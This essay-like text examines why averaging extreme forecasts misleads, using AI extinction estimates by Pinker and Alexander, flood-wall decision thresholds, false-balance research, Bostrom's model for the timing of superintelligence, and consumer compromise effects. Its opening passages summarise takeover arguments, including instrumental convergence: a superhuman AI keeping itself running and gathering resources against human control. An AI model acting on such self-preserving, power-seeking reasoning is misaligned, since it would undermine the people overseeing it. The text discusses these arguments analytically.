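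They also disagree about what a superhuman AI would do, and progress in mathematics is much weaker evidence on that question. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says an AI that turned people into paperclips because it had only one goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build it and give it power. He thinks people who fear a takeover wrongly assume that intelligence brings a will to power because the two happen to occur together in humans.

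Pessimists have a reply that doesn't require a will to power. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and gather resources, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It answers the point about human instincts but not Pinker's claim about engineers and institutions, who might notice the problem and decline to hand over control. According to Robbins, Pinker also sees some protection in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to give that power away. Neither can cite a case of a superhuman AI to settle this.

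A midpoint between the two men would need two numbers. Pinker puts Alexander's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He doesn't answer with a rival figure of the same kind, and Robbins quotes him as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". So an editor who wanted the middle would have to invent Pinker's half of it:

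| Figure invented for Pinker | Arithmetic mean with 25% | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.06% |

The arithmetic mean is little more than half of Alexander's number whatever number the editor invents, and the geometric mean depends mostly on the invented number. Neither mean is a compromise between two judgements, because the editor made up one of the numbers.

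Dates would be no easier to judge. Pinker mocks *AI 2027* by noting that its most likely year was about six weeks away when he wrote. But Alexander's own forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives only a 25 percent chance that AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2034.

Splitting the probability into parts is more useful. Suppose a reader who agreed with Pinker in 2022 gave a 5 percent chance that AI would greatly surpass people this century, and a 2 percent chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes the probability of extinction by that route 0.1 percent. If the progress since then persuades the reader to raise the 5 percent to 80 percent, the result is 1.6 percent, which is sixteen times higher but still far below Alexander's estimate. The reader has learned a good deal from the exchange without meeting Alexander halfway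 on anything. The remaining gap comes entirely from the 2 percent, which depends on goals, control and institutions.

*Wizards and prophets of AI*, an earlier draft essay that mentions both men, suggests that the deepest disagreement is about how well anyone understands the subject. That seems right about their dispute over probabilities. Pinker thinks the evidence is too thin to support them, and Alexander thinks people have to act on some estimate anyway, so no number would be a midpoint between their positions.

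### False balance in the news

False balance means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Reporters have decent reasons to quote both sides, since they often can't judge a technical dispute and don't want to favour either one. The practice goes wrong when readers assume that both sides have equal evidence because both were quoted.

The best-known study is *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They sorted a sample of the coverage by how it treated the human contribution:

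| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of coverage |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 52.7% |
| Both, but with emphasis on human causes | 35.3% |
| Emphasis on doubts about human causes | 6.2% |
| Human causes only | 5.9% |

By then, scientists were much closer to agreement than the largest category suggests. Outright denial was rare in these papers, so most of the distortion came from treating both sides evenly.

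The pattern later faded. In *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007), Maxwell Boykoff found that US newspapers still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 but less so in the next two years, and that British papers showed no major divergence. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, studied 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. They judged that 90 percent represented human-caused warming accurately, though several conservative papers did significantly worse. The 2004 figures are therefore out of date as a description of the press, at least on whether people are warming the planet.

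Experiments suggest that quoting one expert from each side affects how much agreement readers see among experts, even when they know how many experts take each side. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants exactly how many members of an expert panel took each side of various issues. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side saw less agreement overall than those who did not, and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even where the consensus was strong.

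Readers who have the full count of expert opinion make a mistake if they let a pair of opposing comments change their estimate of how far experts agree. If an editor always prints one comment from each side, a panel split 97 to 3 and a panel split 50 to 50 produce the same pair of comments, so the pair contains no information about the split. The comments might still contain a good argument, but Koehler's participants were rating agreement, and they already had the count.

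In *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), Megan Imundo and David Rapp ran three experiments on climate change in which participants read reports that presented the scientific consensus and a contrary view as equally valid. The reports lowered participants' estimates of how far scientists agree. A weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies, made those estimates more accurate. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found that people who read a balanced article about vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided. All these studies measured reactions to short texts soon after people read them, so they are better evidence that balance can mislead than of how much it has shifted public opinion over the years.

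A weight-of-evidence statement is only as reliable as the experts' assessment of the evidence. In the early 1980s a reporter could have written accurately that few doctors believed bacteria caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were among those few, and they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. Most fringe claims are never vindicated, and readers who trusted the majority on every medical question that decade would have done well overall. But the consensus on ulcers had little direct testing behind it, and readers could not have learned that from the number of doctors who agreed. A reporter can help by explaining what the experts' agreement is based on, as well as how many of them agree.

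Neither pessimists nor optimists about AI can be called a fringe. Alexander cites the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while a large minority gave a lower chance. It is also unclear whose opinions to count, because AI researchers know how the systems work, while economists and historians may know more about how societies respond to them.

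Counting publications would also mislead. Swoboda and colleagues found that sceptics of AI existential risk make their case mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. (Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) The lack of rigorous scholarly work could mean that the sceptical case is weak, or that sceptics see little reason to write papers about something they consider far-fetched. Some of the popular arguments aren't about the probability of extinction. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation could be true whether the chance is 20 percent or zero, so a reporter who presents it as the other side of a dispute about that chance is pairing answers to two different questions.

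## When the two possible errors do not cost the same

People who agree on the evidence and the probability it supports still have to decide what to do. Suppose a factory has a 2 percent chance of a fire that would cost its owner $200 million, and sprinklers costing $1 million would halve that chance. The expected cost is $4 million without sprinklers and $3 million with them, made up of $2 million in expected fire losses and the $1 million price. So the owner should buy them, despite being 98 percent sure there will be no fire.

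In general, let p be the probability of a loss L, and suppose a precaution costing C removes a share e of the risk. On average the precaution saves p × e × L, so it is worth its price when

p × e × L > C, or p > C/(e × L)

For the sprinklers, C is 1, L is 200 and e is one half, so the threshold is 1 percent. *How political blinders hinder thought*, an essay about philosophers' reactions to AI, also makes the point, without algebra, that a risk needn't be especially likely to be worth insuring against.

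Suppose the river town's four-metre wall would cost $10 million and entirely prevent a $200 million loss. The threshold is then 5 percent, so the optimists, at 1 percent, should vote against the wall, and the pessimists, at 20 percent, should vote for it. A resident who settles on the middle estimate of 8 percent should also vote for the full-height wall. If the wall cost $50 million, the threshold would be 25 percent and even the pessimists should vote no.

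The threshold also determines whether it matters how people average two forecasts. Both averages of the AI forecasts, 10 percent and 1.7 percent, would justify a precaution if the threshold were 1 percent, but only the 10 percent average would if it were 5 percent.

### The height to plan for

Some decisions are about how much to do. Suppose the river floods a village downstream in most decades, so everyone wants a wall and they disagree only about its height. Each centimetre the wall is too low costs the village nine times as much as each centimetre it is too high.

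Let F be the chance that the worst flood of the next fifty years stays below the top of the wall. Another centimetre is wasted money with probability F and prevents damage with probability 1 − F. If a missing centimetre costs u and a surplus one costs o, the village should keep building as long as (1 − F) × u is greater than F × o, and stop when

F = u/(u + o)

With u at 9 and o at 1, F is 0.9, so the village should build to the 90th percentile, the height that the worst flood has a 90 percent chance of staying below. The median would be right only if the two errors cost the same. If surplus wall cost nine times as much as missing wall, the village should build to the 10th percentile.

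Two hydrologists can agree on the median and still recommend very different walls:

| Chance that the worst flood stays below this height | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 75% | 1.9 m | 2.6 m |
| 90% | 2.4 m | 4.0 m |

Here the less certain hydrologist should recommend the higher wall, even though people often treat uncertainty as a reason to do less until the science is settled. The hydrologist's wider range of possible floods includes higher ones, and being unprepared for those does the most damage.

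The rule doesn't always favour building. In the river town, if the only flood to worry about has an 8 percent chance, the 90th percentile is no flood at all. The rule would then justify a wall only if a missing centimetre cost more than 11.5 times as much as a surplus one (92 divided by 8). The rule also assumes that every missing centimetre does equal damage. Where water coming over the top ruins everything whatever its depth, the village should instead ask whether each extra stretch of height lowers the chance of that enough to justify its cost.

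A villager who plans for four metres should still answer "a metre and a half" when someone asks for a median forecast. If people confuse the plan with the forecast, the hydrologist may add a safety margin to the estimate, the engineer may add another to the design, and the council may round up the result just in case. Nobody will then know how large the total safety margin is.

### How much evidence to demand

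Some philosophers think scientists can't fully separate making a forecast from judging how bad an error would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that.

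If Rudner is right, demanding proof of a danger before acting on it is not neutral. A council that refuses to build the $10 million wall until it is 95 percent sure of the flood is acting as if the wall cost $190 million.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people act on them. Tests might make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, and that might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so no single standard of evidence can be right for it. Jeffrey's division of labour suits the river town, where the hydrologist can report 8 percent and the council can work out the threshold for acting.

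Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which again requires a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. A hydrologist can reduce that problem by reporting a range. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the more practical objection that scientists have to make such judgements long before they have a probability to report.

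Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for tumours. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat liver twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, and got different tumour counts each time. In the last re-examination, seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify some of the tissue and settled it by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then set limits that are too loose, while one who calls them all cancer may cause rules that are too strict. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved this, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats were visibly damaged.

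Douglas doesn't count the harm an error would do as evidence. A flood isn't more likely because it would do more damage, and a pathologist who sees tumours because they want dioxin banned is doing bad science. Harm matters only in choosing which mistake to risk when the evidence leaves a choice. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends a version of Rudner's conclusion, for scientists who advise governments.

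Jeffrey seems right about who should weigh the cost of the wall, and Douglas seems right about how much judgement goes into the hydrologist's 8 percent. The hydrologist can address both points by reporting the doubtful choices and the figure each would produce. Otherwise the council may apply a cautious threshold to a probability that was already estimated cautiously.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

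Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that can wait, such as whether to develop wild land. Wild land can be developed later, but development is permanent. A planner who expects to learn more about the land's value therefore has an extra reason to wait. Economists call this benefit of waiting option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof. If D and W are the future values of the land developed and wild, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

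option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

which is never negative. Suppose D is 10, and W is equally likely to be 4 or 14. A planner who must decide now compares 10 with an average of 9 and develops. A planner who can wait to learn W will keep the land wild if it is worth 14 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 12. The option value is 2, so waiting is better if it costs less than 2 in lost income. The planner doesn't have to dislike risk for this to hold.

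Pessimists often argue that some harms, above all extinction, cannot be reversed. But precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that policy costs may be impossible to recover, as when money goes into equipment with only one use. A flood wall is an example. Suppose the town's council thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right, which makes the average probability 10.5 percent. Suppose also that a gauge upstream would show within five years which camp is right.

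| Choice | Expected cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| Build the wall now | $10 |
| Install a gauge and decide in five years | $8, plus the gauge |
| Wait five years without a gauge, then build | $12.1 |

Waiting, with or without a gauge, exposes the town to five years of flood risk, which costs $2.1 million on average. With a gauge, the council then has an even chance of needing the $10 million wall and an even chance of safely going without one, with a remaining expected loss of $1.8 million if it does. So if the gauge costs less than $2 million, waiting with one is the best choice. Without a gauge, the council takes the same risk and learns nothing. Fisher stresses that an option to postpone has value only if the decision maker will learn something by waiting.

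The same condition applies to proposals to delay advanced AI. A delay leaves people free to build the technology later, but that is worth little unless researchers use the time to find out how dangerous it is or to make it safer.

### Lives on both sides

In October 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's move from mathematics to AI safety prompted Gowers to do a simple version of the threshold calculation. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1 percent, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.1 percent of the eight billion or so people alive. (He means 0.1 of a percentage point. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a thousandth of itself would save about 1.6 million.)

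Gowers didn't need to be a pessimist to find this persuasive. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried to be. The calculation is sound as far as it goes, and some mathematicians' careers are a small sacrifice compared with eight million lives. But it doesn't show that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much. It also doesn't support measures that require much larger sacrifices, such as halting AI development, until someone has counted those sacrifices, which may include lives.

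The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extinction from AI, notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an AI far more capable than people might cure most of what kills them. He compares the decision to build such an AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

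In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people would gain only 20 years, the break-even risk falls to 33 percent.

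In a more realistic version, safety research lowers the risk over time, and the question is how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. A year's delay then lowers it by two percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of people die in that year. Bostrom's formula puts the best delay at about eight months. It would be about nine years if the risk started at 50 percent, and zero if it started at 5 percent.

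These calculations rebut anyone who treats delay as harmless or thinks a 10 percent risk of extinction alone settles the matter. But the model counts only people already alive, as Bostrom acknowledges. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to the omission of future generations and of any discussion of consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble on their behalf.

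Counting future people changes the answer greatly. A cure for ageing that arrives ten years late does them little harm, but they lose everything if humanity dies out. Bostrom cites his 2003 finding that, on this wider view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction, though not automatically, because other dangers may destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), weighs those dangers against the danger from AI and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

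Both sides can point to enormous losses, but those losses don't necessarily cancel out. One can be a thousand times larger than the other, and the comparison depends on whose lives count and how much a delay would improve safety. Someone who concludes that a moderate policy is right just because both sides have huge stakes hasn't compared the losses.

### Precautions with risks of their own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader objection to arguments from caution. In 1998, environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even without full proof of cause and effect, and that the activity's supporters should bear the burden of proof. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong principle of this kind "leads in no direction at all", because regulation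 and inaction both create risks and the principle therefore forbids both.

Cass Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more than equal gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind, so plane crashes get more attention than heat waves.

This is a good argument against anyone who invokes caution on one side only. In the river town, a wall may encourage people to build houses behind it, so that a flood high enough to top the wall does more damage than before. The threshold rule can include this if we add a precaution's expected harm to its cost. If the factory's sprinklers had a 1 percent chance of going off by mistake and ruining $100 million of stock, their expected cost would rise from $1 million to $2 million, and the threshold would rise from 1 to 2 percent.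 Since the factory's risk of fire is 2 percent, the sprinklers would then just break even.

Sunstein's argument is much less effective against weaker forms of precaution. He accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent an unlikely disaster, as governments do with terrorism. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which he quotes, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since "cost-effective" requires comparing costs and benefits, someone could accept both the Declaration and most of what Sunstein says.

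### Vast losses at tiny probabilities

As the loss L grows, the threshold C/(e × L) shrinks towards zero. A large enough loss can therefore justify any precaution at any probability above zero. Pascal's mugger uses this reasoning to persuade his victim to hand over the wallet. In 1956, Jeffrey pointed out that if a prize is worth a thousand times the effort of seeking it, the search is rational even at a probability of 0.001, and that Pascal's wager on the existence of God works in the same way.

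Some arguments about extinction come close to this. Häggström quotes a 2013 claim by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The claim holds only if at least 10 million billion future lives are at stake. With that many lives at stake, Gowers's 0.1 of a percentage point would be worth 10 trillion lives instead of eight million, and almost no sacrifice could outweigh it. Häggström himself fears extinction from AI, but he has said the idea of politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally makes him extremely uneasy.

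One way to keep tiny chances of enormous losses from dominating a decision is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a billion. People often do this, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and what falls below it depends on how they divide up the risks. A million separate dangers of one in a billion each add up to about 0.1 percent, and it would be foolish to ignore all of them. Another way is to put a ceiling on how much any loss can count. That solves the problem of Pascal's mugging, but someone has to choose the ceiling, and all losses above it count the same.

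Looking at where the numbers came from works better. A mugger can make up a big threat as easily as a small one, so a listener should find the threat less believable as it grows. This lets us dismiss invented threats, but gives us little reason to discount a loss whose size we know independently, such as the death of everyone alive.

It is also often unclear whether a very small effect is good or bad. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity and a similar chance of dooming it, the expected benefit is close to zero however many lives are at stake. For example, an AI safety project could make AI slightly safer or speed up its development. Anyone who claims that an action slightly reduces a risk therefore needs some evidence that it doesn't increase the risk instead.

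Even at the AI optimists' 0.12 percent risk, the expected loss is nearly 10 million people, counting only those now alive. The worry about Pascal's mugging has more force when someone claims that a single grant or speech has a tiny effect on the fate of the galaxy. But contributing a small share to a large joint effort is ordinary. If a thousand researchers together lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each would have saved an average of about 8,000 lives in expectation.

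### Half a flood wall

Jeffrey used a frozen lake to show that some decisions don't come in degrees. Someone who is 80 percent sure the ice will hold can offer a bet at odds that match that confidence, but can't choose to fall only part way in if it breaks. Testing the ice with one foot may be useful, but skating on half the lake isn't a compromise between skating and staying home.

The two-metre wall has this problem because the $200 million flood would crest at three and a half metres. Suppose the two-metre wall costs $4 million and the four-metre wall still costs $10 million. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice. The last two rows add a 20 percent chance of a smaller flood, cresting at a metre and a half. Either wall would stop this flood, which would otherwise cost $30 million.

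| Floods the town faces | No wall | Two metres | Four metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large flood, 1% chance | $2m | $6m | $10m |
| Large flood, 8% chance | $16m | $20m | $10m |
| Large flood, 1%, and small flood | $8m | $6m | $10m |
| Large flood, 8%, and small flood | $22m | $20m | $10m |

If the large flood is the only danger, the lower wall is never the best of the three choices, and it is the worst when the probability of that flood is above 3 percent.

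With the small flood included, the two-metre wall is the best choice at 1 percent. It is now a sound policy because it fully protects the town from a moderate danger that both camps should want to prevent. At 8 percent, the four-metre wall is still much better.

Bostrom describes several ways a pause in AI development could resemble the useless half-wall. It might come too early, so that people think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. It might cover companies but exempt the military, or stop careful developers while less careful ones carry on elsewhere. Or it might halt the training of new models while chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress comes more suddenly when the pause ends. Making the pause complete would solve some of these problems but worsen others. A strict global ban would leave fewer places where developers could evade it, but Bostrom fears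 that it could become permanent or need an oppressive system to enforce it.

He also describes a partial measure that might work well: once developers have an AI capable enough to be dangerous, they could delay its full release for a few months or years to test it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers first have the real system to study, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. If he is right, a short pause would bring most of the benefit of a long one with a fraction of the harm from delay. Whether a half-measure is worthwhile depends on whether the early effort does most of the good or nothing works until the job is nearly finished.

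A half-measure can also be a good hedge when it makes the other half easier to add. The council could build two metres of wall now, on foundations strong enough for four, and install the gauge upstream. If the readings supported the pessimists, the town could raise the wall without starting again. If they supported the optimists, it would have saved most of the cost of the upper half. This plan would make sense if the stronger foundations were cheap and the council would vote for the extra two metres when the readings came in.

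## How the choice of extremes moves the middle

The editor of the river town's paper wants to tell readers how likely a disastrous flood is. The editor invites an optimist, who says 1 percent, and a pessimist, who says 20 percent, and prints the average, 10.5 percent. The following week, a different pessimist takes the first one's place and says 90 percent, which raises the average to 45.5 percent. Unless the second pessimist brought new evidence, nobody has learned anything about the river. But if the wall cost $50 million, and so was worth building only if the chance of a flood was above 25 percent, the paper would have switched from opposing the wall to supporting it because the editor invited a different pessimist.

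| Guests' estimates | Average | Midpoint in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% and 90% | 45.5% | 23% |

Working in odds doesn't solve the problem. The second pessimist still makes the result nearly five times higher. As with the AI forecasts, an optimist can bring the result close to zero by naming a small enough number.

The median of many residents' estimates of flood risk is a safer guide than the midpoint between two extremes, because one extreme estimate can't move it far. But the median still depends on who is in the sample. People who attend flood-defence meetings will give a different median from people who own riverside building plots.

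Taking the midpoint also rewards exaggeration. A pessimist who believes the probability is 20 percent, and knows the editor will average it with 1 percent, can get 20 percent into the paper by claiming 39. The optimist can't do the same, because pulling the average down to 1 percent would mean claiming −18 percent. When the dispute is over a wall, both sides can exaggerate. Pessimists who want four metres can ask for eight, and optimists who want no wall can propose levelling the old earth bank and building houses on it.

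Salary arbitration in American baseball discourages exaggeration. The player and the club each name a figure, and the arbitrators must choose one of the two, so whoever exaggerates more is likely to lose. The rule works only because the arbitrators form their own estimate of what the player is worth. An editor who had their own estimate for the river wouldn't need the midpoint.

### Cameras and calculators

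The position of the middle matters because it often influences people's choices, at least when they shop. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among products that were better in one respect but worse in another. The five calculators, for example, ranged from one with 8 functions and a 1 percent chance of needing repair to one with 40 functions and a 9 percent chance. Each student saw three neighbouring models. Among students who saw the 16-function calculator in the middle, 48 percent chose it, compared with 26 percent of those who saw it at the end of the range. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the eleven comparisons were statistically significant. Psychologists call this the compromise effect.

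Simonson proposes that people who can't decide which quality matters more choose the option that is easiest to justify. The middle option is also the safest when a critic's tastes are unknown, because it can't be very far from what the critic wants. That would explain its appeal to officials and columnists, who have to defend their views in public. But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a pilot study, the effect was stronger among students who expected to justify their choices to the class, but in the larger study the difference was small and could have been chance.

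An option that nobody can choose may still affect how people choose between the others. Some students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When the page described only those two, 57 percent chose the 12-hour battery. That share rose to 66 percent when the page also described an unavailable 10-hour battery, and fell to 40 percent when it described an unavailable 16-hour one instead.

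Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, found a similar pattern with real cameras from a catalogue. Students split evenly between a $170 Minolta and a $240 one. When other students could also choose a $470 model, 22 percent chose the cheapest, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive. Adding the $470 model cut the cheapest camera's share by more than half and slightly raised the middle one's, even though the middle one was closer to it in price. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people give a product's disadvantages more weight than its advantages. This would favour the middle option, which has only small disadvantages compared with either extreme, while each extreme has a large one compared with the other.

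The pull towards the middle isn't always even, because people may dislike only one of the extremes. Students choosing between a $40 cassette player and a $150 one split 51 to 49. With a $65 player added, the cheapest fell to 9 percent, but the most expensive still got 43 percent. These students were avoiding low quality much more than high prices.

Later research supports the compromise effect but makes its size less certain. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The effect varied greatly with study design and tended to be weaker when people traded price against quality, as with the cameras. *Where are the context effects?*, which covers 23 papers and 29,538 observations, found strong effects on relative shares but only weak ones on absolute shares. In the camera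 study, the middle model's share of all buyers rose only from 50 to 57 percent, but its share among buyers of the two cheaper cameras rose from 50 to 72 percent. A third option can therefore change the relative shares of the other two without winning many new customers for the middle one.

The attraction effect, a related finding, has held up less well. It is the tendency to prefer an option more when a clearly inferior version of it is also available. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) reports failed attempts to replicate each of the five studies its authors knew of that had found the effect with realistic products, including two by Simonson and Tversky. These failures are a reason for caution about applying results from classroom questionnaires to shopping, let alone politics, though they don't refute the compromise effect.

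### From products to beliefs

These experiments mostly involve choices between products, such as cameras, where there is no correct answer. A buyer who doesn't know how much quality matters to them may be wise to choose the middle option. But how well the evidence supports an estimate of a flood's probability doesn't depend on which other estimates an editor prints beside it.

A few experiments come closer to questions of fact. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) found the compromise effect in a perceptual task, where personal taste shouldn't matter, and when students judged which of three suspects had probably committed a crime. Each suspect had two eyewitness statements against them, one stronger than the other. Students chose the suspect with the middle pair 48 percent of the time and a suspect at the end of the range 38 percent of the time.

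Anchoring may be related. It is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just considered, even an obviously wrong one. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) argues that it happens partly because uncertain people dislike giving extreme answers, so they don't move far enough from the number they started with. If so, a guest who says 90 percent could raise readers' estimates even if they think the guest is wrong.

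Researchers don't seem to have run the most direct test, which would be to give some people forecasts of 1 and 20 percent for a disaster, give others forecasts of 1 and 90 percent, with the 90 no better supported than the 20, and compare the two groups' own estimates. The effect may be smaller than the shopping studies suggest, because Soll and Larrick found that people who hear another person's estimate often keep their own or adopt the other person's instead of averaging the two. A reader who already agrees with the optimist may ignore the pessimist, whatever number the pessimist gives.

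### Radicals who help moderates

Campaigners have long argued over whether their most extreme allies make them look reasonable or discredit the whole cause. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this question, with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about an activist group whose demands and tactics varied, then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same.

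In the second experiment, both groups campaigned on climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants supported the moderate group more after reading about the stone-throwers (an average of 73 out of 100) than after reading about the marchers (69). They also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. The results were much the same in an earlier experiment on animal rights.

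The moderates' gain in support was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, violent or disruptive tactics also reduced support for the group that used them by about four times as much as they raised it for the moderates.

The group's demands had no such effect. Participants supported the moderates about equally whether the other group wanted to end fossil fuels in 15 years or in one. This counts against the theory that an outrageous proposal makes a milder one look sensible, since most people would find a one-year deadline outrageous. If the same is true of AI, someone who politely calls for a worldwide ban won't make a licensing scheme more popular. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than carefully written mission statements. They also found that the radicals increased support for a moderate organisation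 but not for climate policies.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments may overstate how much moderates benefit, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast. The radicals' reputation might carry over to the moderates if the gap were longer, or if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were really one. Simpson and colleagues did not test these conditions. But in another experiment, with 1,407 Austrian adults, radical climate activists increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed those actions.

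Outside the laboratory, the results are less clear. Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads and throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting, did not turn the public or policymakers against the goal of net zero emissions, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026). Its effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters but, compared with moderate ones, increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act. Similarly, a town could start to dislike its loudest pessimist and also worry more about the river.

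### The Overton window

The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming unacceptable to voters. Advocates can try to shift it by publicly arguing for a policy outside it, hoping that nearby ideas will start to look moderate.

Either side can try to make its position look like the middle by demanding something more extreme. Someone who wants AI companies to pass safety audits can call for a permanent halt to AI development, and someone who wants weaker audits can call for repealing every AI law. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that this tactic may work less well than the people using it expect.

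The window describes what people will tolerate hearing, which is poor evidence about what is true, so arguing for something outside it isn't necessarily a trick. If a hydrologist has good reasons to believe the flood has a 90 percent chance of happening, saying so gives the town useful information, even if everyone else thinks it sounds hysterical. If the hydrologist says 20 percent instead to seem reasonable, the editor's average with the optimist's 1 percent falls from 45.5 to 10.5 percent. Understating the risk can therefore distort the midpoint as much as exaggerating it.

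### "Doomer" and "accelerationist"

An editor can also set the extremes by choosing what to call people. "Doomer" combines a high estimate of the probability of disaster, a gloomy temperament and a wish to slow or stop AI, while "accelerationist" combines a low estimate, a cheerful temperament and a wish to go faster. Some people proudly call themselves accelerationists, but "doomer" is more often an insult. Even Dario Amodei, who has warned of catastrophe for years, uses "doomerism" for something he opposes.

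As in the river town, a person's probability estimate, feelings and policy preference don't have to go together. A nurse might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, find that terrifying, and want a ban. Neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" fits the nurse, and a listener couldn't learn from either label what evidence the nurse has.

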